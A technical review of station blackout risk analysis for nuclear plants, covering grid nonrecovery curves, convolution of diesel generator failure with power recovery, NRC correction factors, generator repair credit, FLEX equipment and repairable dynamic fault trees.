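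Counting long outages doesn't settle the eight-hour probability either. In 14 outages, the expected number that last more than eight hours is 0.01 on the exponential curve and 0.12 on the lognormal. The most likely count on both curves is zero, which matches the record. Even if 19% of all outages lasted more than eight hours, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 14. An estimate far below 0.19 therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve. An analyst would need a record of several hundred outages to tell the exponential and lognormal curves apart by counting the long ones.

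The same limits apply to any small set of recovery times, including one collected from AI agents. It can give a fairly good estimate of the typical recovery time, but it contains few or no examples of the slow recoveries that matter when a lot of time is available. The choice of curve matters less when the available time is short, and Kelly's three models give similar results for a blackout with 1.3 hours available.

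Analysts have tried to get around the shortage of data in different ways. After the blackout of August 2003, analysts at EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, enlarged their set of grid-related losses by adding events that they presumed to be precursors of such losses. The added events improve a recovery curve only if power returns after them much as it does after a complete loss. In the textbook chapter *More Complex Models for Random Durations*, Kelly and Smith (2011) extended the Bayesian approach to the gamma distribution. This gives analysts another possible tail to consider but adds no data on long outages.

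More recent outages suggest that even Kelly's widest interval was too narrow for the country as a whole. Johnson and Ma fitted a national grid curve to 17 later outages, and its nonrecovery probability at eight hours is 0.101, above the upper end of every 90% interval that Kelly calculated. The comparison is imperfect because Kelly's outages came from a single region and apparently mostly from before mid-1987. But applying Kelly's curves to today's grid means assuming that those differences do not matter, and the intervals do not account for the possibility that they do.

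## Combining generator failure and power recovery in a station blackout

A nonrecovery curve measures time from the start of an outage. But in a station blackout, the plant does not need the grid until its last generator stops, which may be many hours later. The analyst therefore has to combine the uncertainty in how long the generator runs with the uncertainty in how long the outage lasts.

Kelly works through the simplest case, with one diesel generator. The grid fails at time zero, and the generator starts and takes over. It has a failure rate of 0.001 per hour and must run for 24 hours, called the mission time. If it fails after t hours, operators have 1.32 hours to prevent core damage, which they can do only if grid power returns within t + 1.32 hours of the start of the outage.

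### Why multiplying the probabilities overstates the risk

In the traditional calculation, the analyst works out two probabilities separately. The probability that the generator fails during its mission is

1 − e^(−0.001 × 24) = 0.0237.

The exponential curve that Kelly fitted to 14 grid outages has a recovery rate of 0.913 per hour, so the nonrecovery probability at 1.32 hours is

e^(−0.913 × 1.32) = 0.300.

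Multiplying them gives 0.0071, or about one loss of grid power in 140.

The probability of 0.300 is correct only if the generator fails at the same moment as the grid. If the generator runs for ten hours first, the outage has to last 11.32 hours to cause core damage, and on Kelly's curve the probability of an outage that long is about 0.00003. The traditional calculation uses 0.300 in both cases. With a low, constant failure rate, the generator is about equally likely to fail in any of the 24 hours, and in most of those hours the grid will almost certainly be working again.

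### The convolution integral

Convolution uses the right nonrecovery probability for each possible failure time. Let g be the generator's failure rate, M the mission time and A the available time. The probability that the generator fails in a short interval dt around time t is g e^(−gt) dt. The probability that the grid is still down when the available time runs out is 1 − F(t + A), where F is the distribution function of the grid's recovery time. Multiplying the two and adding up over every failure time in the mission gives

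P = ∫₀ᴹ g e^(−gt) [1 − F(t + A)] dt.

If the grid has a constant recovery rate λ, then 1 − F(t + A) is e^(−λ(t + A)), and the integral has an exact solution:

P = g e^(−λA) × (1 − e^(−(g + λ)M)) / (g + λ).

With Kelly's numbers, the term in the large brackets is almost exactly 1, so

P = 0.001 × 0.300 / 0.914 = 0.00033.

This is about one in 3,000, or 22 times lower than the simple product. The difference arises because a generator failure matters only while the grid is down, and the mission is 22 times as long as the average outage on this curve, which is 1.1 hours. About 60% of the 0.00033 comes from generators that fail in the first hour, and 84% from those that fail in the first two.

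Longer outages make the reduction smaller. The next table shows the same calculation with Johnson and Ma's national lognormal curves, keeping Kelly's other inputs.

| Recovery curve | Simple product | Convolution | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's 14 grid outages, exponential | 0.0071 | 0.00033 | 22 |
| National curve, grid outages | 0.0124 | 0.0022 | 6 |
| National curve, weather outages | 0.0186 | 0.0093 | 2 |

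For weather outages, convolution only halves the estimate. About a quarter of these outages last longer than 24 hours, so the grid is often still down when a generator fails late in its mission.

For a given set of outages, the choice of distribution matters much less here than it did at eight hours. Kelly's best-fitting Weibull and lognormal curves both give 0.00037. When g is small, the integral is close to g multiplied by the average number of hours by which outages exceed the available time (counting shorter outages as zero). An analyst can calculate that average directly from the outage record, without fitting a curve. Kelly's 14 outages exceed 1.32 hours by a total of 6.29 hours, or 0.45 hours per outage, which gives a probability of 0.00045. This estimate still depends heavily on one outage of 6.467 hours, which accounts for more than 80% of the excess.

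Kelly also gives the result as a recovery factor, the convolution probability divided by the probability that the generator fails during its mission. The factors below include the uncertainty in the parameters of each recovery curve.

| Distribution | Mean recovery factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.016 | 0.0038 to 0.037 |
| Weibull | 0.022 | 0.0048 to 0.055 |
| Lognormal | 0.025 | 0.0039 to 0.071 |

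The equivalent factor in the simple product is 0.300, about four times the upper end of the widest interval, so parameter uncertainty alone does not remove the advantage of convolution in this example. The probability of the whole sequence is much less certain than the recovery factor, because the generator's failure rate is also uncertain. With the lognormal curve, the sequence probability has a mean of 0.0006 and a 90% interval from 0.00001 to 0.0024.

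A constant failure rate also ignores that real generators are more likely to fail in their first hour of running than in later hours. *Loss of Offsite Power Modeling* (Buell, 2015) gives the values for the NRC's plant models as a 0.0038 probability of failure in the first hour and a rate of 0.001 per hour after that. Using these values in Kelly's example raises the convolution result from 0.00033 to 0.00088, because the extra failures come when the grid is most likely to be down.

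### Correction factors in the NRC's plant models

The NRC has its own risk model of each US nuclear plant. A program called SAPHIRE turns the event trees and fault trees in each model into a list of cut sets. A cut set is a minimal combination of failures that can cause the harm. In one example, grid power is lost, two generators stop running, and grid power does not return within an hour. The standard calculation multiplies the probabilities in each cut set, so it has the same time-zero problem as Kelly's simple product.

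*Proposed SPAR Modeling Method for Quantifying Time Dependent Station Blackout Cut Sets* (Schroeder and Buell, 2010) describes a convolution method for these models. *Convolution correction factor adjustments on static PRA models for event assessment* (Knudsen, Wood and colleagues, 2017) explains how SAPHIRE applies convolution from version 8 on. The program first calculates a cut set's probability in the standard way, then integrates over the failure and recovery times to get the exact probability. It multiplies the cut set by a convolution correction factor, which is the exact probability divided by the standard one. In Kelly's example, this factor would be 0.00033/0.0071, or 0.046. It is larger than Kelly's recovery factor because the cut set already includes the nonrecovery probability of 0.300.

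The correction factor has to change when the condition of the equipment changes, for example when an inspection finds a generator in worse condition than usual. Knudsen and colleagues warn that keeping the old factor can make the result either too high or too low. Suppose a defect raises the generator's failure rate in Kelly's example to 0.1 per hour. Failures come earlier on average, and the correct factor rises from 0.046 to 0.109. An analyst who kept the old factor would underestimate the risk by more than half.

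According to the NRC, the plant models have separate correction factors for different recovery times, such as 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. Some plant owners instead give the generators a mission time of less than 24 hours. In Kelly's example, a mission time of 1.1 hours would give the same result as the integral. The NRC tells its analysts not to combine a shorter mission time with a correction factor, since that would count the same credit twice.

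### Several generators and common causes

If a plant has two generators and needs only one, the blackout begins when the second one stops. Both failures have to happen during the same outage, so the simple product overstates the risk even more. With two independent generators and Kelly's other inputs, the simple product is 0.00017 and the convolution is 0.0000007, about 235 times lower.

A common-cause failure stops several generators for a shared reason, such as a flood in the generator building. If they stop together, there is only one failure time to integrate over, so the NRC's models use the correction factor for a single generator, as Buell explains. For independent failures, the models have separate factors for one, two, three or four generators that stop while running.

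These rules change which failures appear to matter most. Suppose common causes stop both generators at 2% of the failure rate of one generator. Common causes then account for 46% of the risk from the pair in the simple product, but 90% after convolution, because the integral removes nearly all of the risk from two separate failures. A plant owner who looked only at the simple product would overvalue making each generator more reliable and undervalue protecting them from common causes.

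Cavaluzzi (2015), in *Time-Based Risk-Informed Safety Margins*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of two installed generators and a third kept in a separate building. For 24-hour outages, adding the third generator made the system about a third as likely to fail. But for the most likely outage lengths, reducing common-cause failures was the most effective improvement.

With three generators, the calculation needs several integrals. For the South Texas Project plant, Rodi (2012), in *Algorithms for Incorporation of Dynamic Recovery*, used a triple integral for three separate failures, a double integral for a shared failure of two generators plus a separate failure of the third, and a single integral for a shared failure of all three. Counting recovery this way, including generator repair, cut about 88% from the estimated probability of a blackout long enough to damage the core.

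### A Korean comparison

Kim (2024), in *Comparison of event tree/fault tree and convolution approaches*, tested the traditional calculation on a blackout with more equipment. The grid fails and none of the emergency generators start, but the plant still has an alternative diesel generator and a steam-driven feedwater pump. The pump needs no alternating current, but it does need batteries, which last four hours. Core damage follows one hour after both the alternative generator and the pump have stopped.

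The available time therefore has three parts: the time the alternative generator runs, the time the pump then runs on batteries, and the final hour. Kim's convolution formulas include all three. In the event tree, operators have one hour to restore power if the pump fails and five hours if the batteries run out, no matter how long the alternative generator ran first.

Kim used US failure data, a 24-hour mission and the lognormal recovery curve for US switchyard outages. To check the formulas, Kim simulated the blackout 100 million times. The convolution result was within 1% of the simulation for each of the six scenarios that lead to core damage. Because the simulation used the same assumptions and data, the agreement confirms the mathematics but not the assumptions.

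| Alternative generator | Pump | Event tree | Convolution | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to start | Fails to start | 0.000095 | 0.000095 | 1.0 |
| Fails to start | Fails while running | 0.002499 | 0.000271 | 9.2 |
| Fails to start | Batteries run out | 0.006041 | 0.006859 | 0.88 |
| Fails while running | Fails to start | 0.000084 | 0.000021 | 4.0 |
| Fails while running | Fails while running | 0.002207 | 0.000238 | 9.3 |
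| Fails while running | Batteries run out | 0.005336 | 0.002058 | 2.6 |
| All scenarios | | 0.0163 | 0.0095 | 1.7 |

The largest ratios come from how the event tree models the pump. It uses the full 24-hour mission time, although the batteries can support the pump for only four hours. This raises the probability that the pump fails while running from 2.5% to 14%. The event tree then allows only one hour for recovery after such a failure, as if the pump had stopped immediately. Because it counts too many pump failures, it counts too few cases in which the batteries run out, so one ratio is below 1.

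Kim suggests giving the pump a four-hour mission in the event tree. This lowers the two largest ratios from about 9 to about 1.6, but the total falls only from 0.0163 to 0.0142. Much of the remaining excess comes from cases in which the alternative generator fails after running for a while and the batteries later run out. The generator may have run for most of a day by then, but the event tree allows only five hours for recovery.

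The overall reduction is small compared with Kelly's factor of 22 because the two examples involve different failures. In Kelly's example, the generator always starts and fails later. In Kim's, about 72% of the convolution total comes from cases in which the alternative generator never starts and the batteries run out. The available time in those cases is five hours in both calculations, so convolution doesn't change their result. The benefit of convolution for a plant depends on how much of its risk comes from equipment that fails after running for some time.

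### Batteries and the 24-hour limit

Operators may also need the batteries to restore grid power, because closing the circuit breakers that connect the grid to the safety buses usually takes battery power. The NRC notes that some plants disconnect switchyard breakers during a blackout to make the batteries last longer. Grid power could then return while operators have no way to connect it to the plant. In 2015, Buell wrote that the NRC's models typically did not count recovery after the batteries ran out. By 2025 most of them did, and the NRC was warning its analysts not to count it unless the plant has another way to close the breakers, with written procedures and trained staff.

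Kim counts recovery during the hour after the batteries run out. Without that hour, operators would have four hours instead of five in the most important scenario. The nonrecovery probability would be about 0.28 instead of 0.24, and Kim's total would rise by about 15%. The effect would be larger at a plant where the core stays covered for many hours after the batteries run out.

The mission time sets another limit. Analysts usually assume that a plant will be safe if its equipment works for 24 hours. Rodi explains that by then, workers should be able to bring in replacements for whatever has failed. At Fukushima in 2011, they could not, because the tsunami had cut off the roads. According to NRC, current practice is still to use a 24-hour mission after high winds or earthquakes, provided the plant has reached a stable state. In Kelly's example, a longer mission would add almost nothing to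 the convolution result because nearly all outages end within 24 hours. With the national weather curve, extending the mission to 72 hours would raise the result by about three-quarters.

Kelly's fixed available time errs in the other direction. Allowing for the fall in decay heat would lower the estimate further.

### When one storm damages both

All these calculations assume that when the generators fail is independent of when the grid recovers. Kelly and Cavaluzzi both state this assumption. Without it, F in the integral would have to describe only outages in which the generator fails at time t, and these may last longer than usual.

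Weather is the most obvious reason to doubt that generator failure and power recovery are independent. A severe storm can keep repair crews away from power lines for days and can also flood a generator building, block its air intakes or foul its cooling water. Johnson and Ma attribute 33% of losses of grid power between 2009 and 2023 to weather, up from 16% between 1987 and 2008.

On August 10, 2020, a windstorm cut grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and came close to disabling its emergency generators too. NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) explains that a grid disturbance had already started both generators. At 12:49 the wind damaged every power line to the plant, and the generators took over. About ten hours after the storm, with the grid still down, pressure was building up across the strainers in the water system that cools the generators. According to NRC, storm debris clogged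 one strainer and reduced the flow of water. Operators bypassed it, and the plant regained grid power after about 24 hours.

The NRC presentation *Duane Arnold Energy Center (DAEC) Loss of Offsite Power (LOOP)* gives a different account of the cause. It puts the start of the clogging later in the day, when operators increased cooling of the water pool below the reactor, so the plant's response to the outage would have contributed to the problem. In either account, the outage and the threat to the generators had a shared origin, and a calculation that assumes they are independent would leave out this connection.

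The generators kept running, so the Duane Arnold event was a near miss and cannot show how often storms disable both sources of power. The NRC put the probability of core damage, given what happened that day, at 0.0008. In the NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho*, the estimate rises to 0.0015 when it includes the possible effects of bypassing the strainer, and to 0.0078 without credit for the plant's portable emergency equipment.

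A simple example shows how large the error from assuming independence could be. Suppose nine storms in ten are mild, with a grid recovery rate of 1 per hour and a generator failure rate of 0.001 per hour. One in ten is severe, with a recovery rate of 0.05 per hour and a failure rate of 0.01 per hour. The available time is 1.32 hours and the mission is 24 hours, as before.

| Calculation | Probability of core damage |
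|---|---|
| Convolution for each kind of storm, then averaged | 0.012 |
| Convolution with averaged curves, assuming independence | 0.0028 |
| Simple product of averaged probabilities | 0.014 |

In this example, the convolution that assumes independence gives less than a quarter of the correct value, while the cruder simple product is only slightly too high. The simple product's time-zero assumption offsets the error from ignoring the link between long outages and generator failures. Convolution removes that assumption but still ignores the link.

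An analyst can avoid this error by doing a separate convolution for severe storms, but that requires a generator failure rate for those storms. The national recovery curve for weather is based on only 20 outages since 1997, far too few to estimate that rate.

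## When the repair of a failed diesel generator may be counted

A crew can also end a blackout without the grid by repairing a failed diesel generator. The NRC's plant models count this repair but leave out repairs to most other equipment. The NRC gives four reasons for leaving out the others: core damage would usually come first, emergency procedures rarely cover repairs, the spare part may not be on site, and the procedures direct operators to alternative equipment first. All four can also apply to a diesel generator, so an analyst counting its repair has to show that they do not.

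### What the PRA standard requires

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society publish a joint standard for nuclear PRA. The newest edition is *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). The 2017 version of NRC's handbook reprinted the requirements on recovery and repair from the standard's 2009 edition, and the handbook's 2025 version still cites the main recovery requirements by the same labels.

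An analyst may count the repair of broken hardware only if an adequate analysis or a set of recorded repairs justifies the probability used. The records should come from the plant itself or, if it has had too few repairs, from the industry. Each record must give the time from the discovery of the failure until the equipment was back in service. The analyst must then estimate the probability that repair comes too late to prevent core damage, separately for each accident sequence in which the failure appears. This amounts to reading a nonrecovery curve at the time available in each sequence.

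Recovery, where operators restore a function without fixing the fault, depends more on people than on records. If a generator fails to start because the automatic signal never reached it, an operator could start it by hand. The analyst may count that manual start if the plant has a procedure and trains its operators to follow it (or can justify the omission), if an alarm or other cue would prompt them, and if enough people are on hand. The analyst must also consider lighting, access, tools, time, and any link to earlier mistakes in the same sequence, because a crew that has misread the situation once may keep misreading it. NRC's example is the accident at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stayed open for a long time even as new signs of the problem appeared and new people arrived.

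The standard also requires any recovery action to be plausible and feasible in every scenario where the analyst counts it. The NRC applies the same test to repair.

### Plausible and feasible

Suppose a generator stops at night during a storm. For this test, the NRC asks whether the crew would know what had failed and could reach it through flooding, heat or high winds. It also asks whether they would have the tools, the spare part and enough light to work with the power out, and whether people with the right skills are on site or would arrive an hour later with the rest of the emergency staff. The battery power and cooling water that the generator needs must also be available, and the crew must have time to diagnose the fault, fix it, restart the generator and get water to the core.

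In general, one unfavorable answer rules out credit for the repair, but the NRC allows exceptions in unusual cases. A missing procedure may not matter if the job is simple and within a technician's ordinary skills. An analyst may also count a repair if the exact fault is known and a crew could diagnose and fix it quickly.

The exception for known faults matters because NRC analysts use the handbook mainly to assess real events and inspection findings. If inspectors learn that a generator had a bad relay for a month, the analyst has to estimate the risk of losing the grid during that month. Because the fault is known, the analyst can estimate the chance of a failed repair from the details of the job instead of from industry records. NRC suggests starting with how long the real repair took and what went wrong during it. An analyst who assumes a faster repair in an emergency needs a reason,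 such as that the crew had another working generator and so may have had no need to hurry.

NRC analysts treat observed failures as certain, but they account for the chance that an observed success, such as a repair, might not have happened. In one of the handbook's examples, a worker visits a running pump and stops it before an oil leak destroys it. The analyst has to include the chance that the worker would have arrived too late, when the pump was already beyond repair.

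### How long generator repairs take

Baranowsky's *Evaluation of Station Blackout Accidents at Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1032, 1988) plots repair times for failed generators, using data from the late 1970s. The median was about eight hours, compared with 0.6 hours for the return of grid power.

Idaho National Laboratory later assembled a much larger set. Bower and Schroeder (2016), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1997–2014*, had no data on repairs under emergency conditions. As a stand-in, they took 1,093 records of how long a generator was unexpectedly out of service between 2005 and 2014. They fitted a Weibull curve, the same family that Kelly tried for grid outages. With t in hours, it is

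1 − F(t) = e^(−(t/19.552)^0.703).

This curve has a median of 11.6 hours and a mean of about 25 hours. The recovery rate falls from about 0.09 per hour after one hour to about 0.03 per hour after 24 hours.

Generator repair helps little in a short blackout. The probability that a failed diesel generator is still unrepaired is 0.88 at one hour and 0.59 at eight, while the weighted national curves give nonrecovery probabilities of 0.66 and 0.25 for the grid. The gap is much smaller for weather outages, with a nonrecovery probability at 24 hours of 0.25 for the grid and 0.32 for a generator. Repair therefore matters most in blackouts where the grid is slow to return.

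Bower and Schroeder found that the Weibull fits well at short and moderate times but less well at very long ones, where a lognormal is better. They warn against using the Weibull to estimate the slowest 5% of repairs, which on their curve take more than 93 hours. The laboratory has since moved its analysis of repair times from its reports on grid outages to its reports on generators (Ma 2023, *Enhanced Component Performance Study*).

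According to Buell, the NRC's models use one set of repair curves for all plants. A plant with a full parts store and a diesel mechanic on every shift gets the same credit for repair as a plant with neither, unless an analyst changes the model.

### Routine outages as a stand-in

Repairs during routine operation may take longer than repairs in a blackout. Baranowsky points out that a plant could typically keep running for 72 hours or more with one generator out of service, so the crew had no reason to rush. Plants may also have used the time for other maintenance on the generator. The NRC's own calculations of how long a fault lasted add more time, because they count equipment as back in service only after workers have removed the safety tags and the equipment has passed a test, whereas a crew in a blackout would want power first.

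Real losses of grid power offer some support for faster repair. Baranowsky counted 19 such losses through 1983 in which at least one generator failed, ran in a degraded condition or was unavailable. In most of them, the degraded generators still met minimum requirements and crews promptly restored the failed ones. This is the most relevant evidence because the crews were working without the grid, but the cases are few and Baranowsky gives no repair times for them.

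There are also reasons to expect slower repair in a blackout. People make more mistakes under stress, and they would be working without normal power while some of their colleagues tried to reconnect the grid. The damage could be worse too. Generators have protective trips that shut them down when something goes wrong, but plants bypass some of these trips in an emergency so that the generator keeps supplying power. Wood, in *Summary of EDG protection trips bypass risk significance assessment*, an NRC staff note, considers the possibility that a generator would then run until it was beyond repair. A trip during a routine test could have stopped the same generator with only minor damage.

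In *Investigation of Repairability of Failures in PRA (Project DIOR)*, a Nordic industry project, Sparre, Håkansson and colleagues (2022) studied failures of pumps, batteries and diesel generators. For pumps, they found the recorded time out of service unreasonably long for the severity of the faults, so they used the hours of hands-on work and added an assumed wait. They assumed four hours for simple fixes by technicians on shift, such as replacing a fuse, and eight hours for repairs by maintenance staff, because those staff are at the plant for only a third of the day.

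The length of the assumed wait strongly affects the credit for repair. The Nordic assumption is that maintenance staff cannot complete any repair in the first eight hours, but on Bower and Schroeder's curve, 41% of generators are back in service by then.

Nobody has enough data from real blackouts to correct the curve. The table shows how much the nonrecovery probability would change if every emergency repair took half or twice as long as estimated from routine outages.

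| Hours after failure | Fitted curve | Half as long | Twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 72 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

In the first four hours, the bias changes the result by less than a fifth because most generators are still broken in any case. At 72 hours, the highest value is more than ten times the lowest.

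### Where the repair goes in the model

An analyst can add a recovery event to an event tree, a fault tree, a single accident sequence or a single cut set, and this choice determines how widely the credit applies. The NRC's blackout event tree has a branch for generator repair, but the right probability depends on the time available, which differs between cut sets. After SAPHIRE generates the cut sets, its rules can replace a general repair event with one for the time available in a particular cut set.

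The model also has to allow for a repaired generator that fails again. If q is the probability that repair comes too late and p the probability that the generator then fails to restart or keep running, the probability of having no power from it is

q + (1 − q) × p.

NRC gives 0.027 as the typical probability that a generator fails while running during its mission. With a q of 0.59, including this probability raises the total only to 0.60. If an analyst claimed a q of 0.01 for an easy repair, the total would be 0.037, nearly four times the claimed q. The true p would be somewhat lower than 0.027, because a repaired generator has only the rest of the mission to run.

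For an inspection finding, the NRC compares a base version of the model with a version that includes the fault. The analyst has to decide which of them, if either, should include repair. Suppose that without repair the base version gives 2 cases of core damage per million years and the version with the fault gives 20, and that repair would multiply both by 0.7. With no repair in either version, the fault adds 18 cases per million years. With repair in both, it adds 12.6, and with repair only in the version with the fault, it adds 12.

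NRC expects the choice between the last two to make little difference in most cases. Under its rule, recoveries that the plant has planned in advance belong in both the base model and the version with the fault, while a repair specific to the observed fault belongs in the version with the fault. If the base model already includes a value for generator repair from industry data, the analyst keeps it there and uses the fault-specific estimate in the other version.

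### Portable equipment after Fukushima

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC required US plants to prepare for long blackouts. The plants' plans, known as FLEX, include portable equipment that can keep the core cool without the usual power supplies. When operators conclude that a blackout will be long, they declare an extended loss of AC power. They then disconnect less important equipment to save the batteries and bring in the portable equipment.

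In the NRC's models, these cases move to a separate event tree, which covers only blackouts where cooling worked at first and the reactor is not leaking coolant. In other blackouts, the crew would probably not have time to connect the FLEX equipment, so the models do not credit it.

FLEX can extend the available time from hours to days. The separate tree counts both the return of grid power and the repair of a generator at 24 and 72 hours.

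However, deploying the portable equipment can prevent the repairs that the models count. At most plants, if only the minimum staff are on site, the people working on the generator have to leave it to set up the FLEX equipment. Many plants also disconnect battery-powered equipment that the generator needs to start or run. NRC therefore tells its analysts not to count generator repair after the declaration unless the plant has enough people to continue the repair and the procedures and training to reconnect what the generator needs. Late grid recovery similarly depends on whether operators can still close the breakers.

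Ignoring the condition on generator repair could cause a large error. If the crew stops work on the generator after one hour and does not return to it, the nonrecovery probability on Bower and Schroeder's curve stays at 0.88. A model that assumes the work continues would use 0.32 at 24 hours and 0.08 at 72 hours, which are too low by factors of about 3 and 11.

Moving the crew can still be the right decision. Using preliminary estimates for the Catawba plant, Wood found that FLEX lowered the core damage frequency from 39 to 32 per million years of reactor operation. Without FLEX, removing the credit for generator repair raised the frequency by only 1.9. With FLEX, the increase was almost as large, at 1.8, probably because much of the benefit of repair comes from blackouts in which FLEX cannot help.

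These FLEX estimates are also uncertain, because plants have little experience with the equipment or with deploying it in an emergency. In December 2025 the NRC's base models still had FLEX credit switched off, and analysts had to turn it on for each assessment. The agency planned to make the credit standard, perhaps as early as 2026.

### How much credit to give

One argument for generous credit is that crews do repair generators, sometimes quickly, and a model that ignores this can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one sequence would damage the core once per million years and leaves one hour for repair, while another would damage it 1.5 times per million years and leaves 24 hours. Without repair, the second looks worse. Applying the probabilities from Bower and Schroeder's curve lowers the first to 0.88 times per million years and the second to 0.47, so the first deserves attention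 sooner. Sparre and colleagues give a similar reason for their project, which is that analysts now model scenarios of 72 hours or more, such as a loss of cooling in a fuel storage pool, where leaving out repair is less realistic.

At real plants, though, crediting generator repair seems to have little effect on the total. Wood removed this credit from the NRC's models of three plants (the model of a fourth, Brunswick, had none). The frequencies below are per million years of reactor operation and exclude outside hazards such as earthquakes and hurricanes.

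| Reactor | Core damage, all causes | Core damage from blackout | Increase without generator repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catawba 1 | 39 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Sequoyah 1 | 69 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| Braidwood 1 | 18 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

Blackout risk rises by 19% to 32%, but total risk rises by less than 5%. Only Catawba's increase is above 1 per million years, the level below which the NRC considers an increase very small. Wood also reports that most plant owners' PRAs do not count the recovery of any failed equipment, and that NRC analysts have discussed removing generator repair from their standard results. The main argument for keeping it is its use in judging inspection findings, since a finding may concern a generator and a 30% change in blackout risk can then matter.

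The credit has a larger effect when the model includes storms. Adding earthquakes, hurricanes and high winds raised the increase at Catawba from 1.9 to 3.0 per million years. But a storm can keep mechanics and parts from reaching the plant, and a curve based on routine outages does not include those delays, so it is weaker evidence for the credit during storms.

One argument for strict limits on repair credit is that a needed part may be missing. A repair that takes four hours with the part on the shelf may take days without it, and an analyst building a general model cannot know which part will break. This is a good reason to limit the credit in general models, but it is weaker once the fault is known, because the analyst can check whether the plant has the part in stock. Sparre and colleagues also judge that plants could most likely fix all but the most severe faults with parts they have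 on site.

Shared causes are another reason for caution. If a design flaw breaks the same part in two generators, the crew has two hard repairs to make and may have only one spare part or none. But some shared causes are easy to reverse. Sparre and colleagues examined 47 events in which a shared cause affected several pumps. In 21, the pumps needed no real repair, mainly because someone had left part of the system in the wrong position. Another five needed a moderate repair, and up to 21 required replacing or rebuilding a pump or a large part of one. An average repair time would not describe the easy or the hard repairs well.

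An analyst can also count the same recovery twice. If a failure rate leaves out generators that operators started by hand after the automatic signal failed, the repair curve must leave them out too, as Baranowsky's repair times do. An analyst would also be double counting by treating two portable pumps as separate chances of recovery when both need the same hose and the plant has no spare.

The NRC limits repair credit to one failed component per system, on the grounds that staff would concentrate on the generator with the less serious problem. If that repair failed, they would probably turn to other equipment instead of the second generator. Multiplying the eight-hour nonrecovery probability by itself for two failed generators (0.59 × 0.59 = 0.35) seems to assume that two crews work independently.

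This limit can be too strict if an analyst simply uses 0.59, because a crew with two broken generators can choose which one to repair. If the repair times are independent and the crew can tell at once which generator will be quicker to fix, the chance that the quicker repair takes more than eight hours is 0.34, the same as the product. The chance is 0.59 if the crew has to guess and stays with its first choice, or if a shared cause makes both repairs equally long. The right value depends on how well the crew can diagnose the faults before starting work, which the records of routine outages don't show.

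## Repair in a dynamic fault tree with one repair crew

When two generators break and the plant has one repair crew, the crew starts on the second generator only after finishing the first. A nonrecovery curve for a single generator does not show how this delay depends on what else has failed. A repairable dynamic fault tree can represent this dependence because its repair box sets the order of the crew's repairs.

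*Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example from railway signaling. The system has a high-voltage cabinet (HVcab) and a relay cabinet, joined by an AND gate at the top of the tree, so the system fails only when both are down. HVcab is a single component. The relay cabinet has a primary unit, P, and a spare, S, joined by a spare gate. One repair box covers all three components with a fixed priority: HVcab first, then P, then S.

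### One system failure, step by step

The table follows this tree through an invented series of failures. Repairing P takes 8 hours, HVcab 20 hours and S 4 hours.

| Hour | Event | Crew works on | Waiting | Relay cabinet | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P fails, S takes over | P | | Runs on S | Up |
| 3 | S fails | P | S | Down | Up |
| 5 | HVcab fails | P | HVcab, S | Down | Down |
| 8 | Crew finishes P | HVcab | S | Runs on P | Up |
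| 28 | Crew finishes HVcab | S | | Runs on P | Up |
| 32 | Crew finishes S | | | Runs on P, S on standby | Up |

HVcab has the highest priority, but the crew does not leave P when HVcab fails at hour 5. In the formal model of *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (Monti, Budde and D'Argenio, 2020), a repair can start only when the crew is free. The system is therefore down for three hours, the time left on P's repair. At hour 8 the crew starts repairing HVcab, although S has waited longer. A longer version of the paper (Monti, D'Argenio and Budde, 2019) also defines a repair box that repairs components in the order they failed, which would send the crew to S, and one that chooses at random.

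S is out of service for 29 hours, although its repair takes only four. If each component had its own crew, S would be back at hour 7 and the system would be down for two hours instead of three.

Repair times in plant records run until the equipment is back in service, so they include any wait for a crew. Using them as working times in a repair box would count that wait twice, because the model already includes it. The hands-on hours that Sparre and colleagues collected for pumps would fit better.

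### What repair adds to the gates

With repair, an AND gate fails only if all its inputs are down at the same time. If HVcab fails and the crew fixes it before the relay cabinet fails, the system keeps running even though both cabinets have failed. An AND gate recovers as soon as one of its inputs recovers, while an OR gate recovers only when all its failed inputs have recovered.

A spare gate fails when the primary unit is down and no spare is available. It recovers when either the primary or a spare comes back. The modeler chooses what happens to a working spare when the crew finishes repairing the primary. In the doctoral thesis *Extended Fault Trees Analysis supported by Stochastic Petri Nets*, Codetta-Raiteri assumes that the primary goes back into service and the spare returns to standby. Monti and colleagues assume the same. A real operator might instead leave the spare running and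 keep the repaired unit in reserve, which avoids a second switchover. The two rules give different results if the units fail at different rates or if switching itself can fail.

Shared spares need a further rule. Suppose two spare gates share one spare, and both have lost their primary units. When the crew repairs the spare, only one gate can have it, and the choice may determine whether the system survives. Monti and colleagues therefore require the analyst to specify which gate gets the spare.

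Priority-AND gates cause more disagreement. Ruijters and Stoelinga's transfer switch, for example, matters only if it breaks before the main component fails. Suppose the component fails first, the spare takes over, and the crew repairs the component and returns it to service. Later the switch breaks, and then the component fails again. The spare cannot take over, so the system is down.

Under Codetta-Raiteri's rule, only a component's first failure counts. That failure came before the switch broke, so the order is wrong and the gate does not fail. In the semantics of Monti and colleagues, the gate resets when its second input returns to service, so the new failure counts and the gate fails. Resetting gives the right answer here. The first-failure rule would suit a system that the first failure had permanently changed, for instance by blowing a fuse that nobody replaces.

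The gate also needs a rule for when it recovers. Monti and colleagues keep it in a failed state until the second input works again, even if the crew has already fixed the first. Budde and colleagues illustrate the reason with a pump that may short-circuit only after a leak; fixing the leak does not undo the short circuit.

Two inputs can also fail at the same instant, for example because they share a power supply. Monti and colleagues treat this as a failure of the gate. They note that other authors require a strict order, leave the result open, or exclude trees in which this can happen.

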